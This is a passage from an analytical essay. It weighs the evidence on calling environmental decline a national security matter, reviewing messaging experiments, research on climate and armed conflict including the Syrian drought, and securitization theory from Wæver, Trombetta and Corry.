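*The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications* (Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland, 2019) tested this suggestion on 1,850 people from Mechanical Turk. Each participant read that climate change threatened either national security or the environment. The text attributed the warning to military leaders, climate scientists, Republican leaders, Democratic leaders or "some groups".

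Naming military leaders made people more likely to regard climate change as a threat to national security. Among Republicans who read the security message, the increase was 0.47 points on a five-point scale. But naming military leaders did not significantly change support for laws to promote renewable energy and energy efficiency, even though Bolsen and colleagues used one-tailed tests in their tables, which are easier to pass than the usual two-tailed tests.

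The security warning did worse when it came from climate scientists than when it came from an unnamed source. Readers became less supportive of the laws and less sure that climate change was happening. Perhaps readers thought scientists shouldn't be talking about war, though the experiment cannot confirm this.

Bolsen and colleagues designed their study to compare messengers, but their published averages also allow a rough comparison of the security and environmental messages when neither named a source. The security message seems to have produced no more support for the laws than the environmental one. On a seven-point scale, Democrats' support averaged 6.43 after the security message and 6.45 after the environmental one. Republicans' support averaged 4.55 and 4.76, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

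Ordinary soldiers may be more persuasive than generals, because people are less likely to suspect them of political ambition. In *A call to arms for climate change?* (2021), Motta, Ralston and Spindel tested a soldier's message on about 1,700 American adults. Some read an opinion piece in which a soldier with ten years in the Army described climate change as a danger to national security. Others read a piece by a climate scientist, a soldier's piece about the environment or, in the control group, a short history of baseball.

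The soldier's security piece had a large estimated effect on the most conservative readers. About 38% of them accepted that humans were causing climate change, compared with 16% in the control group. They were also more likely to be very concerned about it (31% compared with 19%), though the statistical evidence for this effect was weaker. Yet none of the pieces changed conservatives' views on policy. Motta and colleagues suggest this may be because the pieces did not recommend any particular policy.

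A similar experiment gave nearly the opposite result. *Do Source cues or frames matter?* (Payne, Gainous and Merry, 2021) varied both the message and its source, and found that attributing a message to the US military generally weakened belief in human-caused climate change, among Democrats as well as Republicans. The Environmental Protection Agency was a more persuasive source. Building a campaign on military messengers would be risky when their effect varies so much between studies.

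### Patriotic messages around the world

The best evidence against Deudney comes from messages that appeal to patriotism. In *Effects of system-sanctioned framing on climate awareness and environmental action*, Mason, Vlasceanu and Jost (2024) told people that protecting the environment was patriotic and necessary to preserve their way of life. In a large, nationally representative American sample, the message increased belief in climate change, support for environmental policies and willingness to share climate information. It had these effects on conservatives as well as liberals, which is hard to reconcile with the view that appeals to national feeling are self-defeating.

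The results from other countries were less encouraging. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports on a much larger project, which compared 11 ways of encouraging climate action among 59,440 people in 63 countries. Across all countries, the patriotic message raised belief in climate change by about 0.85 points on a 100-point scale, policy support by about 0.74 points, and the share of people willing to post climate information by nearly 6 percentage points. The most effective approach for each outcome had at least twice the effect, and having people write a letter to someone in a future generation raised policy support by 2.6 points.

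Mason and colleagues found that the patriotic message was moderately successful in Brazil, France and Israel but backfired in Germany, Belgium and Russia. These comparisons were exploratory, and with so many countries, a few would probably show a negative result by chance. Still, a patriotic campaign that works in one country may fail in others whose cooperation that country needs.

The project also let people help the environment by working through a tedious number-checking task. The researchers paid for a real tree for every page completed. None of the 11 approaches increased the number of trees, but when Vlasceanu and colleagues allowed for the time each one took, the patriotic message and four others had a positive effect. *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, which analysed the data by ideology, found a less welcome pattern. Kim, Stanley and colleagues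 (2024) report in *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* that the message raised policy support only among liberals and led conservatives to plant fewer trees.

Kim and colleagues repeated the 2010 experiment that had made the patriotic approach well known, using 567 American adults where the original had used 41 New York University students. The patriotic message had no clear effect on whether people intended to behave in environmentally friendly ways. It did seem to affect whether they signed petitions, but in opposite directions for different people. Among those most inclined to defend the existing social order, 49% signed most of the petitions after the patriotic message, compared with 34% without it. Among those least inclined to defend it, 47% did so after the message, compared with 61% without it. Further checks did not confirm either difference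 separately, so this is weak evidence that patriotic messages attract some supporters and put off others.

These studies count against Deudney's assumption that national feeling always brings "us against them" thinking. People can love their country's forests and rivers without thinking of an enemy. But a patriotic message differs somewhat from a national security message, because it asks people to look after something they value and need not suggest that anyone is attacking it. The success of patriotic messages in the United States is therefore not strong evidence that national security messages would work equally well.

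### Concern at home and cooperation abroad

Most of these experiments measured people's concern, or their support for policies that a government can adopt by itself. Deudney worried mainly about cooperation between countries, which few studies have measured. A voter could become more alarmed about climate change, support solar power at home and still oppose a treaty that benefits China.

The experiment by Motta and colleagues is a partial exception. The policies they asked about included an international agreement to limit carbon emissions, and the results were similar for all of them. The soldier's security message therefore did not noticeably increase or reduce support for an agreement among conservatives.

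A British study by Matthew Lockwood, summarised by McCright and colleagues, also asked about help for other countries. Compared with an argument about climate change, an argument about energy security raised support for expanding renewable energy but had no effect on support for giving developing countries money to deal with climate change. This fits the idea that appeals to national security help mainly with policies that serve the nation directly, but it does not show that they make people less generous.

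None of these results shows whether a security label raises k, the concern about a rival's gains. A direct test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could describe a treaty that benefits the reader's own country a good deal and a rival more, then see whether people reject it more often after reading a security message. They could also ask whether people would rather spend money on stopping pollution at home or abroad.

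An experiment that lasts a few minutes also cannot show what happens when politicians repeat the same message for ten years. Motta and colleagues acknowledge that people may forget what they read within days. Such forgetting would fit Deudney's expectation that urgency fades, but it would also limit any harm from a single message.

So far, the benefit that supporters of the security label promised looks small, at least when the goal is to change policy. The harm that Deudney predicted is plausible but mostly untested. A campaigner who can choose between messages should probably prefer one without the label, because the label adds little support and carries a risk that nobody has measured well.

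### Marc Levy and the ozone layer

Levy (1995), in *Is the Environment a National Security Issue?*, accepted that an environmental problem could threaten national security if it endangered a country's vital interests, but thought that few problems did. According to The Wilson Quarterly's summary, he ranked acid rain very low, because trees and sport fishing are not vital interests of the United States. The two problems that came closest to direct threats were the loss of the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light, and the possibility of catastrophic global warming.

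Even for these two, Levy doubted that the security label was useful. It would not change what scientists thought about the problem or what governments needed to do. It would attract more attention, but some of it would go to the cost of acting, which could make action harder. He also feared that the public would demand action on the wrong problems, because a 1987 Environmental Protection Agency study had shown that people were poor judges of which environmental risks were most serious.

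The ozone layer was Levy's main example of success without a national security label. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited ozone-destroying chemicals, and they later agreed to phase most of them out. Levy thought the American response may have worked so well because people saw a "public health and chemical hazard problem". Hough agrees that fear of skin cancer and cataracts pushed governments to act, but he calls it a case of human security, meaning the security of people instead of states. Levy and Hough disagree more about the word "security" than about what happened, and neither gives much importance to fear of a foreign enemy.

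This one case cannot show that the public health label caused the success. Experiments on health messages give little reason to think the label is especially persuasive. *Communicating the health implications of global environmental change*, a review of such studies, includes six that measured whether people intended to live more sustainably. None of the six found that a health message did significantly better than an environmental message, a national security message or no message at all.

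Ozone was also an easier problem than climate change. A few companies made most of the harmful chemicals, and substitutes were available or being developed. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that refused to join, which made staying out less profitable. In the lake example, a penalty that reduced the payoff for defecting alone from 3 to 2 would raise the critical value of k from 1/3 to 1, so even two fairly suspicious governments could keep their agreement.

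## Whether environmental decline causes war between states

Some of the writers who linked the environment to security expected shortages and pollution to cause wars. The ecologist Arthur Westing wrote in 1986 that scarce and unevenly distributed resources can lead "to national rivalries, and, of course, to war". Deudney admitted that few ideas seem more intuitively sound. Hitler wanted conquests partly to make Germany self-sufficient, and Japan invaded Southeast Asia for oil, tin and rubber as the Western colonial powers tightened an embargo. But Deudney thought such wars had become unlikely, mostly because of changes that had little to do with the environment.

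### Trade, conquest and substitutes

One of these changes was the recovery of trade. World trade had collapsed in the 1930s, so a country without oil could not count on buying it. By 1990 states routinely bought what they needed from places they did not control.

Conquest had also become very expensive, even for invaders with advanced weapons, because a population that resists is hard to subdue. France had learned this in Indochina and Algeria, the United States in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. Manufacturers were also learning to make almost anything from plentiful materials such as iron, aluminium and silicon. Deudney pointed out that the prices of nearly all raw materials had been flat or falling for decades, even though the world economy had grown.

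Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 was an obvious counterexample. Deudney called it exceptional because Iraq had the world's fourth-largest military, while Kuwait had the third-largest oil reserves and hardly any army. Although the conquest was easy, Iraq held Kuwait for less than seven months before a coalition drove it out.

Later events have weakened the argument about prices the most. Many raw materials became much more expensive in the 2000s as China's economy grew. China responded mostly by buying mines and signing contracts abroad, which suggests that trade can keep the peace even when materials are scarce.

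But trade can also fail. *El Niño Will Supercharge Shocks Like the Iran War* (Ellison, 2026) describes "generational shocks to global energy and food security" from the war in Iran. These shortages resulted from a war rather than causing it, so they don't contradict Deudney. But governments that cannot rely on foreign suppliers have more reason to want control of supplies, as Germany and Japan did in the 1930s. The difficulty of conquest does not always deter invasion either. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, apparently expecting a quick victory.

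The Canadian political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon raised a different objection in *On the Threshold*. He doubted that markets and inventions would solve poor countries' shortages of water, soil and fish. Nobody pays a market price for a stable climate or a healthy ocean, so their decline barely shows up in prices. Finding substitutes takes money and expertise that poor countries often lack, and it becomes harder when several resources run short at once. Deudney's point about substitutes therefore applies best to minerals, but most environmentalists were worried about other resources.

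### Rivers and dams

People most often mentioned a war over water, since many rivers cross borders and a warmer climate will change how much water they carry. Deudney thought that developing shared rivers was more likely to reinforce peace than to cause war. This development usually requires dams and pipelines, which are expensive and easy to destroy, and an enemy could use a large dam to flood the land below it. Neighbours who depend on such structures could each do the other serious harm, so neither has much reason to attack.

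This argument is less convincing when only one country has the dams. Homer-Dixon thought a river war was most likely when the downstream country depends heavily on the water and is militarily stronger than its upstream neighbour. Egypt and Ethiopia fit this description. Egypt gets 90% of its fresh water from the Nile, according to *The Impact of Climate Change on Conflict* (Koubi, 2025). Yet Ethiopia finished a huge dam on the river's main tributary in 2025, after more than a decade of Egyptian protests, and Egypt did not attack it. Part of the reason is probably that bombing the dam when its reservoir was full would flood Sudan, which lies between the two countries.

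*On the Threshold* describes a similar dispute over the Euphrates. Turkey planned about twenty dams and irrigation systems that would cut the river's average annual flow in Syria from 32 billion cubic metres to 20 billion. Syria was sheltering Kurdish guerrillas fighting the Turkish government. In October 1989 Turkey's prime minister suggested that he might hold back the water unless Syria restrained them, though he later withdrew the threat. Water had made the quarrel worse, but when the two countries came closest to war, in 1998, Turkey was demanding that Syria expel the guerrillas' leader. Turkey massed troops, and Syria expelled him.

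India and Pakistan signed a treaty in 1960 to share the Indus, and it stayed in force through three wars. India suspended it in April 2025 after gunmen killed 26 people in Kashmir, and the two countries fought for four days in May. Here, too, a government used water to pressure a neighbour in a conflict with other causes.

South Africa's support for a coup in Lesotho in 1986 may be the closest thing to a successful use of force for water. South Africa had tried for thirty years to negotiate a supply of water from Lesotho's mountains, and it got an agreement within months of the coup. South Africa said it had acted because Lesotho was sheltering its opponents, the African National Congress. Homer-Dixon accepted that this was a major motive but suspected that water was another.

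These cases support Deudney's conclusion better than his reasoning. States have often threatened each other over rivers but rarely fought over them, and the fear of losing a dam is only one possible reason for this. Koubi notes that countries have often found ways to cooperate over shared water, and buying food from abroad is usually cheaper than fighting for the water to grow it.

### Poverty and shifts in power

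Another scenario begins with falling living standards. Richer groups protect themselves by pushing the losses onto poorer ones, the poor revolt, and authoritarian or revolutionary governments take over. Such governments may then be more willing to go to war. Deudney conceded that past economic depressions had contributed to international conflict, but gave several reasons why an environmental decline might be different:

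- Wealth depends more on savings and efficient production than on cheap resources. Japan has few natural resources and is rich.
- People who are getting poorer may not want to pay for an army. Deudney quoted the strategist Bernard Brodie, who thought that full bellies, not empty ones, predispose countries to aggression.
- In the 1930s, factories stood idle, so military spending could revive an economy. If the economy is short of natural resources, military spending uses up more of them and makes the shortage worse.

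These replies mostly concern the last step, from turmoil at home to war abroad. Deudney offered much less against the earlier step, in which poverty leads to revolt.

Environmental damage could also shift the balance of power between states. A country that gains an advantage might attack a weakened neighbour, or a declining country might strike before it loses more ground. Deudney answered that wealth and military power no longer rise and fall together as closely as they once did. The economies of West Germany and Japan had grown enormously since 1945 without leading to war. He also argued that a country whose economy collapsed completely would soon lose the ability to invade anyone.

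Deudney went further and suggested that even a terrible regional disaster might hardly affect the rest of the world, citing Idi Amin's rule in Uganda, the Khmer Rouge's murder of an estimated two million Cambodians, and the spread of the Sahara. The first two examples don't suit an argument about war between states, because they show that a ruined country can still start a war or provoke one. Amin's army invaded Tanzania in 1978, and Tanzania responded by overthrowing him. Vietnam invaded Cambodia the same year and removed the Khmer Rouge, and China then attacked Vietnam. Neither disaster was environmental, though, and Deudney was right that the wars stayed regional.

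### Pollution and countries that refuse to cooperate

Deudney also considered a country that pollutes its neighbour so heavily that the neighbour resorts to force. He thought such cases were rare because polluters usually harm their own country too.

Finally, Deudney considered the possibility that most countries would agree to protect the climate or the ozone layer and then try to force a major polluter to join. He found this hard to judge because it had never happened. He doubted that force would be useful, since any country industrialised enough to seriously damage the atmosphere would be dangerous to attack.

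Events have supported this so far. The United States has twice announced it was leaving the Paris climate agreement, and no other country threatened to use force. The European Union has instead begun to charge for the carbon emitted in making certain imports.

The argument may not hold for a country that tries to cool the planet on its own. Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere might be cheap enough for a fairly small country to attempt, and it could change rainfall elsewhere. The conflict researchers Nina von Uexkull and Halvard Buhaug mention war over such experiments as an unlikely but very serious danger in *Climate change as a driver of armed conflict* (2026), a brief for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Deudney's reply assumed that only industrial powers could alter the atmosphere enough to matter.

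### Homer-Dixon's evidence from inside states

In 1991 Homer-Dixon proposed that environmental problems could lead to three types of conflict. States might fight over a scarce resource, migration might set ethnic groups against each other, and growing poverty might lead to rebellion. Researchers working with him then studied two cases of each type in detail. He published the results in *Environmental Scarcities and Violent Conflict* (1994).

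The study found little evidence that states fight over renewable resources such as water, forests and farmland. Westing had listed twelve twentieth-century conflicts involving resources, and ten of them concerned oil or minerals. The other two were the Soccer War and the "Cod War" of 1972–73 between Britain and Iceland, which involved very little violence. The Soccer War was also more complicated than a contest for land. The anthropologist William Durham had shown that large landowners in El Salvador were displacing small farmers, many of whom then moved to Honduras.

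There was much more evidence of violence inside states. Homer-Dixon estimated that migration from what is now Bangladesh had increased the population of neighbouring parts of India by 12 to 17 million. In the state of Assam in 1983, members of the Lalung people killed nearly 1,700 Bengalis in five hours. In the Philippines, poor farmers who could not get good land in the lowlands cleared steep hillsides. The soil washed away, and communist rebels recruited some of the farmers.

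Scarcity sometimes contributes to conflict through the decisions of powerful people. In the 1970s, drought and the prospect of food shortages encouraged governments to plan dams on the Senegal River, and these plans made land along its banks more valuable. Mauritania's ruling elite then rewrote the land laws at the expense of black farmers. After Mauritanians killed Senegalese farmers in 1989, ethnic violence broke out in both Mauritania and Senegal. Several hundred people died, the two countries nearly went to war, and Mauritania expelled about 70,000 of its black citizens.

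Homer-Dixon chose places where scarcity and violence seemed to be connected. This is a reasonable way to find out how scarcity might lead to violence, but it cannot show how often it does, because it leaves out places that had scarcity without violence. His definition of "environmental scarcity" also included population growth and unequal distribution. He attributed the migration from Bangladesh mainly to population growth and thought that the country's farmland was generally in good condition. The massacre in Assam is therefore weak evidence about environmental damage, which was Deudney's subject.

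Deudney and Homer-Dixon can both be right because Deudney was explaining war between states and Homer-Dixon was explaining violence within them. Both based part of their explanation on the poverty of the countries that environmental decline hurts most. These countries can seldom afford to invade their neighbours, and poverty also makes it harder for them to help hungry people, settle disputes over land or defeat a rebellion. A drought can therefore make a foreign war less likely and a civil war more likely.

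Homer-Dixon did not rule out wars between states. He thought some countries might become harsh military regimes and attack their neighbours to distract people at home. He named Indonesia as a candidate, but it became a democracy a few years later.

### How much climate affects conflict

Later research has focused on climate, partly because records of temperature and rainfall are much better than records of soil or forests. *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* (Mach, Kraan and colleagues, 2019) reported the judgments of 11 experts, some of whom had publicly disagreed with each other. Each expert gave a six- to eight-hour interview, and the group then met for two days. They considered only organised armed conflict within countries.

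The experts' best estimates were that climate had influenced between 3% and 20% of conflict risk over the previous century. An influence can be small, so these figures are not the share of civil wars that climate caused. On average, the experts thought climate had substantially increased the risk in about 5% of conflicts. They ranked poverty, weak government, inequality between groups and a recent history of violence as much more important.

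According to the International Growth Centre's article *Does climate change cause conflict*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Burke, Ferguson, Hsiang and Miguel averaged the results of many studies and found that a moderate worsening of the climate increases violence between groups by about 2.5%. Many regions may experience two to four times that much worsening in the coming decades, which would suggest an increase of 5 to 10%.

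In 2013 Hsiang, Burke and Miguel put the increase at 14%. Koubi describes this as the effect of 1°C of warming, but the original study measured change in standard deviations, which show how much a place's climate normally varies. If the new figure refers to a change of similar size, the estimate has fallen by more than four-fifths in about a decade. The critics who thought the 2013 figure was too high seem to have been right.

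Effects can be large in particular places even when the average is small. Koubi cites a study of Africa's farmers and herders, who often compete for the same land. A 1°C rise in temperature increased the likelihood of conflict by 54% where the two groups lived side by side and by 17% elsewhere. More rain can also increase violence, because more cattle are worth stealing and the rain washes away the raiders' tracks.

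To study whether weather affects conflict, researchers have also used El Niño, a warming of the Pacific Ocean that returns every few years and changes the weather in much of the world. No government or rebel group can cause an El Niño, so if conflict becomes more common in the places it affects, the weather is probably part of the reason. emLab, a research group in California, describes an earlier study of this kind, which Hsiang and two colleagues published in 2011. It covered 1950 to 2004 and found that the annual risk of a new civil conflict in the tropics was about 3% in the cooler, opposite phase of the cycle and 6% during El Niño.

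In May 2026 a team led by Tyler Bagwell, a statistics student at Rice University, published a study that extends the record to 2023. It covers 555 armed conflicts, according to Table.Media's *Climate fluctuations* (2026), and includes a similar cycle in the Indian Ocean. The team also examined whether the risk of conflict was greater where the cycles affected the weather more, according to Rice University's *Climate patterns may shape where violent conflict risks are amplified*. This is a useful check because coincidence would be unlikely to produce that pattern. The team found statistically significant links between conflict and both cycles. Inside Climate News' *Some Climate Shocks Can Increase the Likelihood of War* reports that the risk rose especially when drought passed a critical level in vulnerable regions, including parts of Africa and Southeast Asia.

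The Joint Research Centre brief rates how well the evidence supports several conclusions:

| Conclusion | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Poverty, bad government and past violence have had larger direct effects on conflict than climate has | High |
| Climate matters more for local, small-scale conflict than for major civil wars or wars between states | Medium |
| Climate affects the course of conflicts more consistently than it affects whether they start | Medium |
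| More warming will bring a higher risk of conflict | Medium |
| Climate change may increase the risk of war between states, for example over rivers or the Arctic | Low |

"Low confidence" means that the evidence is limited or that researchers disagree, not that war is unlikely. States have fought few wars with each other in recent decades, so researchers have little to analyse, and most have studied civil conflict instead.

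The agreement among these sources is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people were involved in several of them. Burke, von Uexkull and Buhaug were all among the 11 experts, and Burke also helped write both meta-analyses. But Burke and Buhaug had long disagreed about how much climate matters, so it is significant that both accepted a modest effect.

### Drought and the war in Syria

The Syrian civil war is the best-known conflict that people have blamed on climate change. Syria had a severe drought from 2007 to 2010. Crops failed, and many farming families moved to the cities. Protests began in March 2011, the government attacked the protesters, and a civil war followed. In 2015 the climate scientist Colin Kelley and four colleagues argued that climate change had made the drought worse and had probably contributed to the war.

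Critics accept that Syria's drought was severe but doubt that it did much to cause the uprising. Von Uexkull and Buhaug find little evidence that the drought or the people it displaced were important in the protests, which were mainly about politics. Uprisings were spreading through the Arab world at the time, including in countries that had not had such a drought. Von Uexkull and Buhaug argue that Syria differed from its neighbours mainly in how brutally its government responded.

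The critics have shown that an uprising could have happened without the drought, but the drought may still have made one more likely. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *The impacts of climate change on violent conflict risk*, credit the critics with correcting exaggerated claims and cite newer studies suggesting that low rainfall was one cause among several, and presumably not the most important.

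Hsiang and Burke (2025), in *Attributing excess conflict risk in Syria to anthropogenic climate change*, tried to put a number on the contribution of climate change, using estimates from 2015. Their formula is

P / P₀ ≈ 1 + βD₀ + βD′

Here P₀ is the risk of conflict without the drought, and P is the risk with it. D₀ is the part of the drought that would have happened naturally, D′ is the part that climate change added, and β is how much each unit of drought increases the risk.

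Winter rainfall was 2.48 standard deviations below normal, and Kelley's team attributed 44% of that shortfall to climate change, which makes D′ about 1.08. Hsiang and Burke took β to be 3.54%, the average from a meta-analysis of 17 studies. Multiplying the two gives an increase of 3.8%, and the natural part of the drought added another 4.9%. The abstract gives the effect of climate change as 3.6%, perhaps because it uses the median instead of the mean. The 90% confidence interval runs from 1.1% to 7.3%.

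The 3.6% is a relative increase, not an increase of 3.6 percentage points. If Syria's risk of civil war without the drought was 2%, a relative increase of 3.6% would raise it by only 0.07 percentage points, to 2.07%. An increase of 3.6 percentage points would raise it to 5.6%, nearly three times the original risk.

If there were 10,000 countries exactly like Syria, 200 of them would have a civil war without the drought. The natural drought would add about ten wars, and climate change would add about seven more. Someone who mistook the 3.6% for percentage points would think climate change had added 360.

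The calculation also assumes that Syria responded to drought like an average country, so it would give the same percentage for any country with the same drought, including one that stayed peaceful. It is a reasonable estimate of the risk as seen from 2000, but it cannot show whether displaced farmers helped start the uprising. Hsiang and Burke also left out the unusual heat of those years, which may have increased the risk more than the lack of rain did. They concluded that climate change was unlikely to have caused most of the risk of conflict in Syria.

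### Civil wars and a hotter world

Since 1990, Deudney's third claim has held up well for wars between states. Its main weakness is that it leaves out civil war. Deudney wrote that the concept of national security had traditionally centred on organised violence. Civil war is organised violence too, and a government that is losing territory to rebels has a national security problem. Environmental decline could therefore threaten the national security of Mali or Sudan without much affecting that of the United States. Civil wars also draw in other states. Russia, Iran, Turkey and the United States all sent forces to Syria.

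Mach and colleagues thought that measures such as crop insurance, cash payments, better grain storage and secure land rights could reduce the risk of climate-related conflict. These are all civilian work, so the risk does not mean that soldiers should take charge of drought policy. The experts in their study estimated a 67% chance that substantial investment could reduce the risk.

Past data are a poor guide to a much hotter world, because they mostly show what happens in an unusually hot or dry year. People may adapt to gradual change, for example by planting different crops, which could make the effect on conflict smaller than in the data. But several bad years in a row could exhaust their savings and make the effect larger. Most studies also cover the years since 1945, when colonial empires broke up and left many weak new states, so their results may not apply to other periods.

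The experts put the chance that climate change would substantially increase the risk of conflict within countries at 13% if the world warms by about 2°C and 26% if it warms by about 4°C. These forecasts are uncertain. Individual estimates for 4°C ranged from 10% to 50%, even though the experts assumed that societies would be no richer or poorer than today.

There is even less evidence on whether environmental decline causes wars between states. Deudney argued that the wars of the 1930s and 1940s were a poor guide to the future because the international system had changed, and the same reasoning applies to the decades since 1990. His argument depends heavily on countries being able to buy what they lack. When drought and fires ruined much of Russia's wheat in 2010, Russia banned grain exports. If harvests failed in several exporting countries at once and they all did the same, importing countries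 could not rely on trade when they needed it most.

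## The reply that environmental problems change what security means

A government may call environmental decline a security matter even if it never expects a war over it. Deudney thought this was a mistake because it would encourage the habits of war, such as looking for enemies, keeping secrets and handing the work to soldiers. Some critics reply that working on environmental problems can instead change how defence officials think about security. After years of dealing with floods and droughts, officials may find that their usual methods do not work, adopt new ones, and come to understand security differently.

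These critics were answering Wæver as well as Deudney. Wæver belonged to the Copenhagen School, a group of researchers whose theory of securitization best explains why Deudney might be right.

### How a securitization works

The theory begins with the idea, from the philosophy of language, that people sometimes do things by speaking. Someone who says "I promise", for example, has made a promise. Wæver argued that "security" works the same way when a representative of the state uses it. A minister who calls a strike a threat to national security is claiming a right to stop it by whatever means are necessary, more than telling the public anything new about the strike.

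In 1998 Wæver, the British scholar Barry Buzan and their colleague Jaap de Wilde turned this idea into a method of research in their book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. A securitization, as they describe it, has four steps:

1. Someone with authority, usually a political leader, names a referent object and says that its survival is at stake.
2. The speaker argues that this danger must come first, because no other question will matter if the referent object does not survive.
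3. The speaker claims the right to break the usual rules, for example by governing by decree or spending money without parliament's approval.
4. An audience accepts the claim.

The first three steps are only an attempt, which the Copenhagen School calls a "securitizing move". It becomes a securitization when the audience agrees. *From 'securitization' of climate change to 'climatization' of the security field* (Oels, 2012) points out that the government does not have to use its new powers, as long as people would now tolerate them.

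The mayor of a city with a nearly empty reservoir might announce that the city will not survive another three months unless she can seize private wells without a court hearing. If the council and the residents accept this, she has securitized the water supply, even if it rains the next day and she never seizes a well. Her attempt fails if they insist that she go to court, however dry the reservoir is.

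In practice, the audience is often hard to identify. For climate change, Oels considers other governments, the general public and the news media, and reaches a different conclusion for each. A large United Nations survey published in 2021 found that most people regarded climate change as a global emergency, but people can believe that and still want their parliament to vote on every measure.

Securitization does not require military force. Wæver called it a coincidence that military force had traditionally been the last resort, and Oels gives the example of governments that rushed enormous bank rescues through parliament. The Copenhagen School's warning is therefore broader than Deudney's. An environmental emergency could damage democracy even without military involvement, by letting officials act without the usual approval.

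### Why Wæver wanted less security

Wæver doubted the common assumption that more security is better, largely because of the Cold War in Eastern Europe. Communist governments there could treat almost any unwelcome contact with the West as a threat to the state's survival, and suppress it with their own police or, as a last resort, Soviet tanks. Western politicians who wanted change, such as the West German chancellor Willy Brandt, tried to make these governments feel safer so that they would have fewer excuses for repression. Wæver's slogan for this approach was "less security, more politics".

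Wæver also denied that security and insecurity are opposites. People in both conditions think they face a serious threat, but only those who feel secure think they have a response to it. It is better still if the question of a threat never comes up. Danes don't so much feel secure from a Swedish invasion as never think about one, although Denmark and Sweden fought each other for centuries. Desecuritization aims at this condition, which is why Wæver usually preferred it.

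Wæver's conclusions on the environment were close to Deudney's. He complained that Ullman and Mathews had no general concept of security. They took the traditional meaning from national defence and added new subjects to it, which is why their articles were full of phrases like "not only" and "more than". He also cited Deudney's suggestion that war may be essential to nationalism.

Richard Moss, another critic of environmental security, feared that the label would favour powerful central agencies, which he thought were unsuited to most global environmental problems. Wæver noted that security is also a conservative idea, since it means defending what already exists, whether or not it deserves protection. For example, a government trying to secure an economy built on coal might end up protecting the coal industry. Buzan accepted that the label could mobilise people, but he preferred to treat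 the environment as part of economics. He wanted "producers, consumers, taxmen and economists" to count environmental costs, and thought this might do more good than giving the state emergency powers.

Eastern Europe is an imperfect guide to climate policy. Communist rulers used the language of security to prevent change, whereas the people who first used it about the climate were often environmental groups trying to make reluctant governments act. But those who warn of a threat seldom control the response. Oels cites research by McNamara and Gibson on environmental organisations that warned of millions of "climate refugees" in the hope of speeding up cuts in emissions. Their warnings instead drew attention away from emissions and towards migration and border control.

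### Trombetta's reply

Maria Julia Trombetta, a scholar of environmental security, answered Deudney and Wæver in *Environmental security and climate change* (2008). She did not deny that security had traditionally meant confrontation and emergency, but she objected that they treated this meaning as permanent. She argued that they asked how the idea of security might change environmental policy but neglected how environmental problems might change security policy.

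Wæver had left room for this objection. He wrote that security gets its meaning from what states and their officials do, and that these practices had changed over time. War had become less central to them and often survived only as a metaphor. If practice gives the word its meaning, new practices should be able to change that meaning.

The old practices tend to change when applied to environmental problems, because there is no enemy to defeat and no final victory. Trombetta argued that people who treat them as security problems turn to prevention, risk management and resilience, which is the ability to absorb a shock and recover. The officials in the dry city might still talk about "water security", but they would mend leaking pipes, charge heavy users more and store water in wet years, none of which requires the mayor to have special powers.

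Trombetta described a shift in the boundary between areas where people accept emergency measures and areas where they expect prevention and ordinary management. Security organisations would take on new roles, and other organisations would begin to provide security. She did not claim that emergency measures would disappear.

As evidence, Trombetta described what a traditional securitization of the climate would look like. The UN Security Council would impose limits on emissions, armed forces would attack polluting factories, and governments would monitor the emissions of individuals. Four years later, Oels found no sign of such measures. She contrasted the slow climate negotiations with the response to the terrorist attacks of 2001 and the financial crisis of 2008, when heads of government held crisis talks and parliaments passed far-reaching laws with little consultation.

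As a positive example, Trombetta also argued that concern about climate security had helped the European Union agree on a common energy policy, which included a plan to raise the share of renewable energy to 20 percent. She later wrote that a securitization should count as successful if it leads to measures that governments would probably not have taken otherwise, even if the measures are quite ordinary.

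The European example does not show that one way of thinking about security had replaced the other, because both supported the same policy. By Trombetta's own account, the policy combined worries about the climate with worries about energy supplies. Russia had cut off gas to Ukraine in January 2006, which briefly reduced the supply to several EU countries. A wind farm that replaces Russian gas reduces emissions and also protects Europe from a possible adversary.

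In 2009, Wæver conceded that arguments for treating climate change as a security threat did not fit his theory. E-IR's *Climate Change, Environmental Security Studies and the Morality of Climate Security*, an essay by the political scientist Rita Floyd, reports his observation that the people making these arguments were mostly asking for a binding treaty, which is part of normal politics. The concession is significant because Wæver originated the theory, but it leaves open whether the speakers had a new idea of security or had borrowed an old and frightening word to ask for a treaty.

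### Threat logic and risk logic

In *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (2012), Olaf Corry gave a different account, distinguishing threat logic from risk logic, which people often conflate. Threat logic means identifying the direct causes of harm and defending against them, while risk logic means managing the conditions that make harm possible.

Fire safety illustrates the difference between a threat and a risk. An arsonist is a threat that the police can end by arresting him. Blocked exits, old wiring and a lack of sprinklers are conditions that make a deadly fire possible even without an arsonist, and somebody has to inspect the wiring for as long as the building stands. Risk logic therefore gives less reason to use emergency powers, but the controls it creates may be permanent.

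Corry called presenting something as a risk "riskification" and argued that it is not a form of securitization. If Corry is right, security may still be much as Deudney described it, and climate policy has mostly developed outside it. On Trombetta's view, security itself has changed, which makes Deudney's warning partly out of date.

Either logic can apply to any referent object. *What's at Stake in Securitising Climate Change* (2013), a working paper from the ClimaSec research project, combines the two logics with three levels of concern: territory, individuals and the planet. A country can protect the same coast by building barriers before the next storm or by helping to cut emissions over several decades. A leader could also demand emergency powers on behalf of all humanity, an attempt at what scholars call macrosecuritization. Protecting something larger or more sympathetic does not by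 itself make the politics less confrontational.

Nor is risk logic always gentle. Oels (2013), in *Rendering climate change governable by risk*, distinguishes three forms of it:

- Traditional risk management relies on scientists to estimate how likely a harm is. The government reduces the danger to a tolerable level, and insurance spreads the remaining cost.
- Management through resilience assumes that nobody can predict or prevent every shock, so people prepare to cope with whatever comes.
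- Precautionary risk management tries to avoid a catastrophe at almost any cost, even when the evidence is thin. It can involve mass surveillance, a burden of proof that falls on suspects, and pre-emptive war.

Environmental lawyers use the precautionary principle to make a company show that its chemical is safe before selling it. The American government used similar reasoning in 2003, when it argued that it could not wait for final proof that Iraq had dangerous weapons. Pointing out that security officials now think in terms of risk is not enough to refute Deudney, because some of that thinking can still lead to war.

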